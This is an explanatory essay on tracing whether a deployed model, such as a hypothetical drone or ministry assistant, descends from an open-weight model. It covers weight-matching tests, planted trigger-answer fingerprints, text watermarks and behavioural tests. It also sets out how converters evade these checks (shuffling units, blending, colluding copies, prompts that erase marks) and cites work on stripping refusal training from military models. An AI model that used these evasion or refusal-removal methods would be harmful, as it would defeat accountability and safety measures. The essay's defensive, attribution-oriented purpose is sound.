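Anyone who reads the paper can exploit a weakness in the exact test. After fine-tuning, a contractor can shuffle the units in every layer, which takes almost no computing and leaves the drone's behaviour unchanged. Suppose they move Linnet's units 1 to 5 in the toy layer to positions 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2. The investigator will still pair every unit with its true counterpart, but the correlation with the original order will be −0.3, the same as for the unrelated model in the table. The test therefore misses evidence of descent that is still in the file.

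Zhu and colleagues' second test gets it back by using the fact that each unit in a Llama-type model has two lists of incoming weights. One list, the "up" weights, produces a signal. The other, the "gate" weights, produces a second signal that turns the first one up or down. The layer multiplies the two together, unit by unit. If the contractor shuffled only the gate weights, each signal would meet the wrong gate and the model would stop working properly, so they have to shuffle both lists in the same way. (Zhu and colleagues conjecture that there is no way around this in general, but they haven't proved it.)

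The investigator therefore pairs the units twice, once by their gate signals and once by their up signals, and compares the two sets of pairs, so the original order no longer matters. For the contractor's shuffled layer, both sets are 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, and their correlation is 1. For an unrelated model, the gate signals might give 2, 4, 1, 5, 3 and the up signals 5, 1, 3, 2, 4, which have a correlation of −0.6.

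The second test doesn't give an exact p-value. Two unrelated models might learn a few similar units by chance, and both sets of pairs could then agree on those units without any common descent. The proof for the first test rules this out, but the second has no such proof. Zhu and colleagues checked its output on the 141 pairs of unrelated models and found it spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be. One of the four values for the two OLMo models was 0.027, which isn't remarkable among several tries.

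All 69 related pairs again scored below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. I'd be more careful with that number here, because 141 unrelated pairs are enough to check that the values are reliable down to about one in a hundred, but not to check them at one in a billion.

The second test, unlike the first, also works when the two models have different shapes. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, which means cutting out parts of the larger model. By comparing every layer of one with every layer of the other, Zhu and colleagues worked out that Meta had removed the 11th, 17th, 23rd and 29th of the original 32 layers. They also found that the surviving units came from all over each layer. A contractor might well prune Linnet to fit it onto a small onboard computer, and this result suggests that an investigator could still match the remaining parts to the original.

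Comparing weights can also identify borrowed parts. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a hybrid, reuses parts of Mistral-7B. In its first layer, Zhu and colleagues found strong matches for several of the attention weights, which control how the model relates words to one another, but no match for the gate and up weights. The second test worked even when they retrained individual layers from scratch.

Older designs such as GPT-2 have no gates, so Zhu and colleagues train a small gated layer to imitate the original layer and run the test on the imitation. GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it scored about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹, while GPT-2 and its unrelated predecessor scored 0.36.

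### Products, alignment and rotation

HuRef, published in 2024, had already tried to get around shuffling by comparing products of weight matrices (the grids of numbers that hold a model's weights). To decide which earlier words matter for the current one, a language model multiplies a "query" by a "key", and only the product affects the result. If a converter doubled all the query weights and halved all the key weights, every number in both grids would change but the product would stay the same. Many shuffles also cancel out in the product.

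In Tang and colleagues' trial, HuRef's products identified 92 of 98 related pairs and matched none of the unrelated ones. They work less well after very long retraining. Zhu and colleagues also describe ways of disguising a model that defeat HuRef but not their own second test.

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes some of HuRef's creators, presents a method for undoing the shuffle before comparing weights. It starts with the embedding table, where a language model stores a row of numbers for each token. A converter can shuffle the columns or flip their signs, but the row for "tank" has to stay attached to the word "tank". The investigator uses the rows for tokens that both models share to match the columns of the two tables, then applies the same correction to the query and key weights throughout the model.

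The converter may also have rotated the query and key weights, which changes all the numbers but preserves the angles between the lists. AWM therefore uses centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the patterns of similarity within each grid. This is like recognising a city from a map turned sideways, because the distances between the landmarks are unchanged.

Zeng and colleagues tested 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs and got an AUC of 1. The related pairs included a coding model further trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, over seven times as many as Llemma. They also included ten language models that developers had extended to handle images, video or sound, the closest cases in these studies to Linnet. No unrelated pair scored above 1.5 percent similarity, but all 90 came from just 20 models, so they are less varied than 90 pairs of separate models would be. The comparison takes under 30 seconds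 on a single graphics card.

Comparing weights could settle whether ChatBIT, which has 13 billion weights, came from the first Llama or Llama 2. Eight known descendants of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 scored between 96.6 and 99.99 percent for similarity to it, while the first Llama of the same size scored 0.74 percent.

However, AWM needs a vocabulary to anchor the alignment. A detector such as YOLOv8 Nano has none, so investigators would have to find another anchor.

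### Spectral methods

Other researchers avoid alignment by measuring something that shuffling and rotation can't change. A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are those amounts. For example, a matrix that doubles a map's width and leaves its height alone has singular values of 2 and 1, and rotating the map doesn't change them. GhostSpec (2026) builds its fingerprint from the singular values of attention weights and matches up layers to compare models of different depths.

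Chen and colleagues use two measures. The first tracks how the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of the squared singular values) changes from layer to layer. Two models with similar patterns get a high score. The measure distinguished among models of independent origin, models in the same series (such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B), and models that share a base.

Chen and colleagues present the middle category as an advance, and they criticise AWM for scoring pairs in that category as low as unrelated models. For attribution, AWM's low score is often better, because models in the same series share a training recipe but not necessarily any weights. If a ministry copied Linnet's published recipe but started from its own random weights, a middling score on Chen and colleagues' measure could make its model look related to Linnet.

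Their second measure tracks how far training has turned the directions of greatest stretching. It is useful once investigators know that two models are related. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on growing portions of one dataset, and the score against the original fell from 0.976 with a tenth of the data to 0.889 with all of it. AWM's scores stayed at 0.998 or above throughout. If the contractor had started from the hobbyist's livestock version of Linnet, a measure this sensitive might help show it, though Chen and colleagues didn't try to identify an intermediate parent.

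*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces a model to eight numbers. The gate weights in each layer stretch their input by different amounts in different directions, and the singular values measure those amounts. From these values, the paper calculates roughly how many directions share the stretching in each layer. Four equal singular values would give 4, and one large value with three zeros would give 1. The method then averages the results within eight consecutive groups of layers, from first to last, and checks whether two models' eight numbers rise and fall together.

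The method made no mistakes on the first 29 pairs. On a larger set of 120 pairs, its AUC was 0.987. At a threshold of 0.9, it found 90 percent of the related pairs and wrongly matched 4 of the 90 unrelated ones (4.44 percent). Eight numbers are probably too few to rule out coincidence.

On the larger set, the results also depended heavily on how many singular values the method used. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it caught 83 percent of related pairs with the 64 largest singular values in each layer, but only 43 percent with the 128 largest. Both settings had been perfect on the 29 pairs. He and colleagues acknowledge that larger models, blends of several models and chance matches in big collections still need study.

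### Following the signal through the layers

Tang and colleagues' method, published in October 2026, runs both models on the same inputs and examines their internal signals. Earlier methods of this kind compared those signals directly, which Tang and colleagues show can falsely match unrelated models. Across seven separately trained language models, they found an average similarity of 0.69 between the signals, even after correcting a known bias in the measurement. When they reset the weights of all seven to random numbers, the average fell to 0.46. Training therefore seems to make unrelated models' signals more alike, presumably because the models learn from similar text. REEF, one of the earlier methods, counts any similarity of 0.5 or more as a match, and in Tang and colleagues' main trial it wrongly matched every unrelated pair.

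Their alternative, TrFP, measures how each layer changes the signal. For every test sentence it records three things at each layer:

- how large the change is compared with the signal coming in
- how much that differs from the layer before
- how far the signal has moved since the start

If a signal of size 10 enters a layer and the layer moves it by 2, the first measurement is 0.2. All three measurements depend only on sizes and distances, so shuffling the units doesn't change them.

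The trial covered 56 models from seven families, with 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. With a threshold of 0.5, TrFP classified every pair correctly. It even distinguished the Qwen2.5-7B family from the Qwen2.5-14B family, which belongs to the same series. Related pairs averaged 0.887 and unrelated pairs 0.248, a narrower gap than with AWM. With only seven families, the unrelated pairs also have limited variety.

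TrFP requires investigators to run the model, so they need working software as well as the weights. They also need test inputs that the converter doesn't know in advance. Tang and colleagues used 200 sentences, but the drone's model would need pictures. Nobody in these studies tried the methods on an object detector like those reported in Scaleout's drone and the V2U.

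## Can a developer plant a mark that outlasts conversion?

Comparing weights doesn't help if investigators can't read them. Suppose the contractor has also turned Linnet into an assistant that runs on a ministry's server and answers officers' questions. An informant with an account could send it questions but couldn't copy its files. Linnet's developer can prepare for this before release by training the model to give a chosen answer to a question nobody else would ask. If the ministry's assistant gives the same answer, it was probably built from Linnet. One matching answer could be a coincidence, and fine-tuning might erase it, so developers plant several.

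### Ten questions and a hash

In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026) plant a watermark of this kind, which they call a fingerprint.

The developer first chooses ten questions. Each can be a string of ten random tokens, which a model memorises easily but an operator can filter out, or a sensible but rare question that the model itself writes. One such question in the paper seems to have been about making a sand mandala on a beach as the tide comes in.

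The developer then uses a hash function to pick a reply to each question. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random. The same text always gives the same number, but nobody can control the number or recover the text from it. The developer lists 256 ordinary replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt", then hashes each question together with all ten questions and the whole list. The last byte of each hash, a number from 0 to 255, determines which reply goes with that question. Because every hash includes all ten questions, changing one word in any of them changes all ten hashes.

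Without the hash, anyone could ask somebody else's model ten questions, record the answers and claim to have planted them. The chance that the hash would pick those same ten answers is 1 in 256¹⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁴, although a forger who needs only a couple of matches has far better odds.

Next, the developer fine-tunes the model on the ten pairs. Operators usually give a model standing instructions, and one that tells it to start every reply with "ANSWER:" would hide a mark that depends on how the reply begins. Russinovich and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write varied instructions and trained the model to give the secret answers under all of them. They also put a few random tokens around each question so the model would learn to ignore noise. To keep the training from changing how the model answered other questions, they mixed in some of those questions, including some on nearby subjects,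 with the model's original answers. Training stopped once the model gave every secret answer with a probability of at least 90 percent, which took between about eight minutes and ten hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors.

Without the varied instructions, telling a model to talk like a pirate wiped out the mark in all three chat models tested. With them, the gibberish questions kept more than 99 percent of their strength (the probability of the secret answer) under seven different instructions, and the natural questions averaged 82.8 percent. This matters because a ministry would almost certainly give its assistant its own instructions.

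To check a suspect model, the investigator asks it the ten questions, works out the right answers from the hash, and counts how many replies begin with the right answer. Two or more such replies count as a match.

### The odds of a coincidence

Russinovich and colleagues assume that an unrelated model gives any one secret answer with a probability of 0.001. The chance that it gives at least two of the ten is then:

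1 − 0.999¹⁰ − 10 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.0000448

The first subtraction removes the case with no correct answers, and the second removes the cases with exactly one. About one unrelated model in 22,000 would pass. A marked model that gives each answer 90 percent of the time would almost never fail.

The figure of 0.001 comes from measurements on four models before marking, where the highest average was 0.00048. Four is a small sample of the models an investigator might meet. If unrelated models chose their replies at random from the list of 256, about one in 1,500 would pass. The formula also assumes that the ten answers are independent. About one in six sets of ten answers will contain a repeated reply, and a model that says "Absolutely" to everything could then match two questions at once. A developer can avoid this by discarding sets with repeats.

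Repeating the test also raises the odds of a false match. Russinovich and colleagues measure how well a mark has lasted by the number of rounds of questions needed to get two right answers with 99 percent probability. One fine-tuned model needed 25 rounds. If an unrelated model's replies vary from round to round and it has a 0.001 chance of answering each question correctly, its chance of passing rises to about 1 in 40 over 25 rounds. The rate they measured for that particular model was far below 0.001, so the true risk there was probably tiny. But an investigator should fix the number of rounds before starting.

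### Odd answers that still sound natural

Ten pairs are enough for one test, but a developer may want thousands because each test can reveal some of them. Each pair also distorts the model a little. If the answer to an ordinary question is a random word, training has to make a very unlikely output likely, and this weakens the model's other abilities.

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) choose answers that the unmarked model could plausibly give but rarely would. Suppose the secret prompt is "For lunch at the seaside we ate", and the unmarked model would continue with "fish" 50 percent of the time, "chips" 20 percent and "sandwiches" 12 percent. Those three words cover the most likely 80 percent of continuations. The developer skips them and picks at random from the next three, which might be "crab", "soup" and "mussels". In the experiments,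 the unmarked model gave the chosen answer an average probability of 1.4 percent.

Nasery and colleagues limited the damage further during training. After each step they moved the weights three quarters of the way back towards their original values, and they mixed in text that the original model had generated. They planted 24,576 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods could, with little drop in its scores on standard tests.

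This way of choosing answers gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on measuring unrelated models. The developer picks among three words at random, so a model that has never seen the choice can't expect to get more than a third of them right. That holds even for a rival that trained on the same text as Linnet and shares its taste for crab. If a suspect gets m of M answers right, and the developer chose each answer from k words, then:

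false-positive rate ≤ exp(−2 × (m − M/k)² / M)

With k = 3, the probability of getting at least 8 of 10 right by chance is at most about 1.3 percent, which is weak evidence for a public accusation. For at least 77 of 100, the probability is less than one in 10¹⁶.

The method is more vulnerable to an operator's instructions. Russinovich and colleagues tested it with prompts such as the pirate one, and fewer than 10 percent of the answers survived. A setting in Nasery and colleagues' software raised this to about 90 percent, but the model then stopped following its instructions reliably, which users would notice.

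### What conversion leaves of the pairs

Quantization hardly affects these marks. When Russinovich and colleagues stored their marked models at 8 bits, most lost less than 0.5 percent of the mark's strength and none lost more than 2.5 percent.

Fine-tuning does more damage, but the marks often survive it. Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned their marked model on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. 77 percent of the pairs survived when 1,024 were planted, and more than 60 percent survived when 8,192 were planted. So planting more pairs lowers the share that survives but raises the number, from about 790 to more than 4,900.

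Russinovich and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on medical conversations, with three passes through the dataset. The natural questions still identified the model within two rounds under every instruction they tried, while the gibberish ones needed up to 25. When they fine-tuned plain Llama-3-8B on Alpaca and then on the medical conversations, the gibberish questions did better, needing at most 6 rounds against 35 for the natural ones. After Alpaca alone, the natural questions needed 270 rounds under one instruction. These results are mixed, although the paper says that gibberish questions survive fine-tuning better.

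These results are fairly encouraging for the ministry's assistant, which still replies in words, but they may not apply to the drone. To make a target detector, the contractor might remove the part of Linnet that writes words and add one that draws boxes labelled "tank" or "truck". The drone's model could then keep most of Linnet's weights but be unable to say "Without a doubt". Using a secret picture instead of a secret question wouldn't solve this, because the planned answer might not be among the new labels. Neither team tested a conversion that changes the kind of output.

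### Marks in the weights and in the text

A developer can also write a mark directly into the weights. GaussMark, published in 2025, adds secret random noise to a chosen set of them. The model tends to assign its own text a slightly higher probability with the noise than without it, and the developer can test for this. An investigator who has the suspect's weights could also look for the noise itself. But that investigator can already compare the weights with Linnet's, so the mark adds little unless each copy of Linnet has a different one.

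Text marks appear in whatever the model writes, so investigators could look for one in an intercepted report.

The usual kind of mark favours certain words. Before each new word, the software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into a "green" quarter and the rest, then makes the green words slightly more likely. In an ordinary 200-word passage, about 50 words will be green by chance. If 80 are green, the passage is very probably marked, since chance would produce that many less than three times in a million. A company that runs its own model can add the mark in the software that picks each word. With an open-weight model, the user runs that software and can switch the marking off, so the developer has to build the preference into the weights. One way is to train the model to imitate its own marked output.

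Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested how long such marks last in Llama-2-7B. The table gives the percentage of 200-token passages they could still identify at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. The passages were continuations of news articles. For fine-tuning, they adjusted all the weights over 2,500 steps.

| Mark | Before changes | Quantized to 4 bits | Fine-tuned on mathematics | Fine-tuned on general web text |
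|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green words, learned by imitation | 99 | 98 | 55 | 22 |
| GaussMark | 99 | 97 | 66 | 29 |
| Unremovable | 98 | 99 | 51 | 23 |

Unremovable adds a fixed preference for certain words to the model's last layer. Despite the paper's title, a user can delete this addition, and standard designs have no place for it.

In a test on GPT-2, Gloaguen and colleagues made the green-word mark last longer by training the model to produce it on about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, they identified 91 to 96 percent of the model's passages, compared with 66 percent for the model trained on 40 million tokens. Fine-tuning on web text still weakened the mark considerably, and giving a large model that much extra training would be expensive.

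More recent results differ on how bad the problem is. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned marked copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on subjects such as mathematics and German. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, detection fell from about 98 percent to 15–25 percent on the subject of the fine-tuning and to 28–40 percent on other subjects.

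Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, report much better survival. They alter the model's last layer so that the words it favours depend on the meaning of the text so far. After fine-tuning a marked Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, they could still identify every passage of news text at the same 1 percent rate, and 69.9 percent of answers to instructions, the kind of text Alpaca teaches. With the older green-word mark, they identified 95.2 percent of the news passages but only 9 percent of the answers. The two teams used different models and training data, which may explain much of the disagreement.

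Both teams found that a text mark fades fastest in text about the subject of the fine-tuning. This makes military models harder to trace, because investigators would mostly intercept text on the subject the contractor trained for. A text mark is also ambiguous evidence of descent. Developers can plant one by training a model on marked text, so another model trained on Linnet's published answers might pick up the mark without inheriting any weights.

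Blending models also weakens text marks. When Gloaguen and colleagues blended a marked model half and half with the unmarked original, detection of the green-word mark fell from 99 to 50 percent. Blending is common, and Scharff and colleagues count over 40,000 blended models on Hugging Face. The disputed Rio model was one. Scharff and colleagues simulate a blend at every step while planting the mark, which raised detection after one popular method of blending by an average of 25 percentage points.

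### A different mark for each recipient

Every mark described so far identifies Linnet, but not the person who downloaded it. A developer who gives a model to only a few recipients can tell their copies apart by planting a different set of secret pairs in each. If Mistral had done this with the model that leaked as Miqu, it could have tested the public file against each partner's set and seen whose copy it was.

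Such a mark identifies the copy that leaked, but not necessarily who leaked it. The recipient may have been hacked, or the leak may have come from the developer. *ZK-Trace* (2026), a scheme for models that detect interference with satellite navigation, gives each client a copy with its own secret code in the weights. The server that issues the copies has all of them, so the code in a leaked copy doesn't show whether it leaked from the server or from the client.

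*ZK-Trace* stores its code in the scales of the batch-normalization layers, which adjust the size of the signals inside a network. Detectors such as YOLOv8 have these layers too, so a similar method might work for a drone's model. But software for small computers often merges these scales into the neighbouring weights.

In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) aim to go further and control how people use a model after they receive it. Ideally, the model would run on the recipient's own machine but work well only on inputs the owner has individually approved. The approval check has to be inseparable from the model's computation, because anyone with the files could delete a check that simply ran first. They prove that this is possible in principle if a very strong form of program scrambling exists, though no scheme can resist an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited approved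 queries.

OML 1.0, the version that was actually built, relies on planted question-and-answer pairs and financial penalties. Its creators call this "next-day security" because the owner catches a violation only after it has happened. That may be enough to deter a company that stands to lose a deposit, but it would hardly stop an arms contractor that never signed an agreement.

Copy-specific marks can't identify who downloaded a model when everyone downloads the same file. A developer could in principle mark each download differently, but a contractor could still give a false name.

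### When recipients compare copies

Recipients who suspect that their copies carry different marks can work together to hide them. Three of them could run their copies side by side and release only the majority's answer. When an investigator asks a question planted in the first copy, that copy gives the secret answer, but the other two give ordinary ones, so the secret answer is not released. The recipients could also refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree, or average the copies' weights into a single model.

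Nasery and colleagues respond by distributing the pairs at random, so that many copies share each one. For example, a developer with 1,024 pairs could toss a coin for each pair and each copy to decide whether to plant it. On average, three colluders would have 128 pairs in common. Their copies agree on those questions, so the colluders see nothing suspicious and release the secret answers. Each colluder's copy contains all 128 exposed pairs, while an innocent recipient's contains about 64, so the developer can tell them apart using its record of which pairs it planted in each copy.

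The number of shared pairs halves with each extra colluder. Ten colluders would share only about one pair out of 1,024, too few to prove anything. With 24,576 pairs they would share about 24, and the chance that a particular innocent recipient had all 24 is about 1 in 17 million. This is one reason the developer needs so many pairs, especially as fine-tuning may erase a good share of them. The defence guarantees only that the developer catches at least one colluder.

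Russinovich and colleagues instead plan the overlaps so that every two copies have at least two pairs in common. For N copies this takes N × (N − 1) pairs, or 90 for 10 copies and 9,900 for 100. This works against two colluding recipients, but three could apparently escape by refusing to answer whenever any of their copies disagrees, unless the developer also plants pairs that all three share.

Averaging the weights is harder to analyse, because a half-strength mark may or may not still work. *BlackCATT* (2026) examines this in federated learning and finds that planting a different mark in each copy isn't enough to trace the colluders. It proposes marks designed with collusion in mind, and argues that colluders can't reliably estimate their chance of being caught, which may deter them. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) instead prepares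 copies of an image generator so that any combination of them is useless. It criticises tracing for identifying colluders only after they have made the combined model.

### Secrets that have to last

Developers have to add all these marks before releasing a model, so a contractor can avoid a new mark by using an older model. Bakshi and colleagues' OpenStamp tests a text by comparing its probability under the marked model and under the unmarked original, whose last layer has to stay private. A developer therefore can't use OpenStamp on a model whose original weights are already public, even for a new release.

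The developer must then keep the secret for as long as the mark might be needed, because the mark is useless without it. A weapon may be discovered years after the model's release, when the staff who planted the mark have left or another company has bought the developer. If the secret leaks, converters can block the questions or train the answers away, and somebody else could plant the same answers in an unrelated model.

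Testing for a mark can also expose it. When the informant puts a secret question to the ministry's server, the operators can record it. Nasery and colleagues advise developers to assume, as a worst case, that every pair becomes public after one test. Chain & Hash uses up its questions faster. Each answer depends on all ten questions, so a developer has to reveal the whole set to prove one answer to outsiders. A developer can plant several separate sets and reveal them one at a time.

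This is less of a problem with a recovered drone, because investigators can test it in a laboratory, where its makers can't see the questions, and nothing published later will change the model inside it. But publication lets the next contractor test a new model for the revealed answers before installing it. A government that finds a match may therefore prefer to keep the questions secret, and other states would then have to take its word for the result.

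## Can a model be recognised from its behaviour alone?

If Linnet's developer planted nothing before release, the informant at the ministry can still give the assistant ordinary prompts and study its answers. The useful prompts have several equally correct continuations, unlike "To be or not to", which almost any language model will continue with "be". After "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate", a model might write "operation", "procedure" or "surgery". Linnet's tendency to favour one of these words came from its original training, and the contractor had no reason to change it when fine-tuning the model to handle military reports better. So the ministry's assistant will probably choose Linnet's word more often than an unrelated model would.

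An unrelated model will also choose that word fairly often, so the investigator has to work out how much agreement is too much to be a coincidence.

### Counting matching words

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) turns this into a statistical test. The prompts are unfinished sentences of 5 to 20 words, like the one about the surgeon, written by five popular language models. The investigator sends the same prompts to the suspect model and its possible source, and compares only the first token each produces. The similarity score is the share of prompts on which the two tokens match.

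No fixed agreement score separates derivatives from other models. Among the small pre-trained models in one of Nikolić and colleagues' collections, two models agreed on a third of the sentences on average, but GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium agreed on 64 percent. The researchers therefore also measure how often the suspect agrees with control models, which are similar models that can't be its source. Linnet counts as the source only if the suspect agrees with it more often than with any of the controls.

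Suppose the ministry's assistant agrees with Linnet on 1,500 of 3,000 sentences and with the closest control on 1,380. To judge whether that gap could be luck, the investigator calculates:

z = (a − b) / √(2p(1 − p) / T)

Here a and b are the two shares (0.50 and 0.46), p is their average and T is the number of sentences. This gives z ≈ 3.1. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in a thousand tries. With only 1,000 sentences and the same shares, it would arise about once in 27 tries.

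Each extra control is another chance for a fluke, so the test uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction. With ten controls, the investigator sorts the ten p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on, up to the largest, which must be below 0.05. If any of them fails, the test reports no match.

An investigator with several possible sources first finds the model that agrees most with the suspect. If that model is a control, the result is again no match. Otherwise, the investigator tests it against all the remaining candidates and controls together. Five candidates and ten controls give 14 comparisons, and a match requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/14.

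Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections from Hugging Face. One had 100 models fine-tuned from 10 sources with 1 to 4 billion weights, and the other had 383 derivatives of smaller models. With 3,000 sentences, 90 to 95 percent of the matches the test reported were correct (its precision), and it found 80 to 90 percent of the real derivatives (its recall, or true-positive rate).

These are good results for a test that uses only one token per question. But every model in the first collection came from one of the ten sources, so the precision figure there reflects only how often the test picked the wrong source. It doesn't measure the risk of accusing a team that had trained its own model. The second collection includes models with no known source, and precision there was slightly lower.

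Precision also fell as the number of sentences rose, even though more data normally makes a test more reliable. The 5 percent limit accounts only for chance in the choice of sentences. If two models are similar for another reason, such as similar training data, enough sentences will make that similarity statistically significant too. The test can show that the assistant resembles Linnet more than the controls, but the investigator has to infer descent from that resemblance.

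The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of controls. When Nikolić and colleagues used four controls picked at random instead of the full set, precision fell to 55 percent on the first collection and below 10 percent on the second, which contains more specialised models. They warn that two independent medical models might give similar answers just because both are medical, and that with general-purpose controls this similarity would look like descent. The same problem would arise with military assistants. The best controls for the ministry's assistant would be other armies' assistants. Investigators are unlikely to have these, but they could make substitutes by fine-tuning several unrelated models on military text.

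The informant's 3,000 half-finished sentences would also look strange in the server's records. Nikolić and colleagues reduce the number by generating 64 candidates at a time and keeping the one on which known models disagree most. About 500 sentences chosen this way gave similar accuracy, although the formal guarantee no longer holds.

The tests covered only models with no more than 4 billion weights, and only cases where nobody was trying to hide a model's origin. Black-box methods did much worse on Shao and colleagues' benchmark than in these tests.

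A test that names one source can also mislead when there are two. If the contractor started from the hobbyist's livestock version of Linnet, both that version and Linnet itself are ancestors. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that returns a list instead. It checks whether any candidate is unusually close to the suspect, moves the closest one onto the list, and repeats until no remaining candidate stands out. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list contained both 96 percent of the time and had 2.1 names on average. The procedure aims to guarantee that the list rarely misses an ancestor. A government about to accuse somebody would instead want a guarantee that the list rarely includes an unrelated model.

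### Models that learned from the same text

Wu, Zhao and Chen (*TokenPrint*, August 2026) measured how far shared training data alone can make models alike. They gave 32 open-weight models from nine families 250 prompts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and recorded the 20 tokens each model ranked most likely to come next. To compare two lists, they divided the number of tokens the lists share by the number of different tokens across both. Two lists of 20 that share 10 tokens contain 30 different tokens, so they score 10/30, or 0.33.

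Common words such as "the" appear on many lists whatever the prompt. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues also measured the overlap between one model's list for one prompt and another model's list for a different prompt, and subtracted it. The table gives the average score before and after the correction.

| How the two models are related | Pairs | Overlap | Corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
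| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| A retrained model and its source | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same group of models, different size | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The top row shows why descent is hard to prove from behaviour. Its three models, from a research series called Pythia, learned from the same text but share no weights, and they resemble each other at least as much as the derivatives in the second row resemble their sources. Another organisation trained RWKV, a model with a quite different design, on the same text, and it matched the Pythia models as closely as they matched each other, so the effect isn't limited to one developer's habits.

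So if a ministry trained its own model from scratch on the same public text as Linnet, this method could make that model look like a derivative of Linnet. Zhu and colleagues' exact test on weights doesn't have this weakness.

The second row somewhat understates how recognisable derivatives usually are, because it contains only three pairs, all involving heavy retraining. A more typical pair, Qwen2.5-32B and the version its developer tuned to follow instructions, scored 0.81. Whether the ministry's assistant could be recognised would depend on how heavily the contractor had retrained it.

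Wu and colleagues then tried to identify the starting model for each of five distilled models, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the output of its own R1 model. The method ranked 33 candidates for each. The correct model came first once and second four times. When it came first, the correct model was a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, but somebody going by size and vocabulary would have chosen the general version.

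In the other four cases, a close relative of the true source ranked first. Two were matched to the instruction-tuned version of the right source, one to another DeepSeek model built from a different Qwen model, and one to a Qwen model from the next generation. When the researchers removed the true source from the candidates, another model from the same developer always ranked first. An investigator whose list omits the true source will therefore still get a plausible but wrong match.

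The method also needs more than ordinary text output. The main results use signals from near the model's last layer, so an investigator would need the weights. Using the final output works slightly better, but the investigator has to see the ranking of possible tokens as well as the one the model picks. Five tokens per prompt work nearly as well as 20 for recognising models from the same group (the AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.87), but a ministry has no reason to show its users even that many.

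An investigator can estimate the ranking by sending the same prompt many times. Wu and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-V3, which they could access only as customers. They sampled 24 first tokens for each prompt, about 6,000 in all, and compared each prompt's most common token with the top-ranked token from each of 13 other models.

The models trained on DeepSeek's output did not stand out as a group. Qwen3-14B, which was not trained on that output, agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 86 percent of the prompts, more than any of the models that were. But a Llama model trained on DeepSeek's output agreed on 79 percent, compared with 69 percent for another version of the same Llama. Training on another model's answers thus seems to have made it behave more like that model, even though it inherited no weights from it. Wu and colleagues recommend the method for narrowing down the candidates but say it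 is not proof by itself.

### What a model refuses to do

Developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, February 2026) uses the traces of that training to identify a model's family.

Researchers feed each model about 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones, and record the signals inside it as it reads the last token of each. Subtracting the average signal for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones gives a list of numbers called the refusal vector. They average these vectors over the middle layers and compare two models by the cosine similarity of the results.

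Xu and Sheng call the refusal vector a behavioural fingerprint, but the main form of their method needs white-box access, so an informant who can only read the model's answers can't obtain the vector. They also outline ways for a model's owner to publish a coded version for others to check, but this would require the ministry's cooperation.

With that access, the method matched all 76 tested derivatives to the correct family out of six. Quantized copies scored at least 0.97 against their source, and fine-tuned ones scored between 0.68 and 0.93. Separately trained models scored close to zero. But two versions with broken safety training scored only about 0.5, and a pruned version of Llama 3.1-8B scored about 0.3 against other models from the same source.

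Anyone converting a model for military use has good reason to break that training. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) found that public models refused up to 98.2 percent of questions written by army veterans, though the veterans had picked questions likely to be refused. The researchers work for a company that builds military models.

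A score of 0.5 is still well above any that Xu and Sheng found between unrelated models, though they tested only eight. They didn't test whether the method works when someone deliberately tries to erase the refusal vector. An investigator who can read the weights can also get better evidence of descent by comparing them directly. The refusal vector might be more useful for detecting changes to the safety training. If the weights closely match Linnet's but the refusal vectors differ, somebody has probably tampered with that training, which suggests what they wanted the model for. That person may not be the contractor, who may have downloaded a version that a hobbyist had already altered.

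### Three suspects

Suppose investigators suspect that the contractor used Linnet in three systems, and they can't read the weights of any of them.

The first is a captured chatbot on a locked machine. Investigators can type anything into it, as often as they like. Nikolić and colleagues' test suits this case well, and if Linnet's developer planted secret questions, they can try those too.

The main complication is that the chatbot may have hidden instructions and may reply to an unfinished sentence instead of continuing it. Wu and colleagues met part of this problem with DeepSeek-V3. Its service puts every prompt into a chat format, so they had to rerun all 13 comparison models in that format. Investigators could do the same, but they couldn't copy the hidden instructions. If the test still works, they get a short list of possible sources, perhaps with Linnet at the top.

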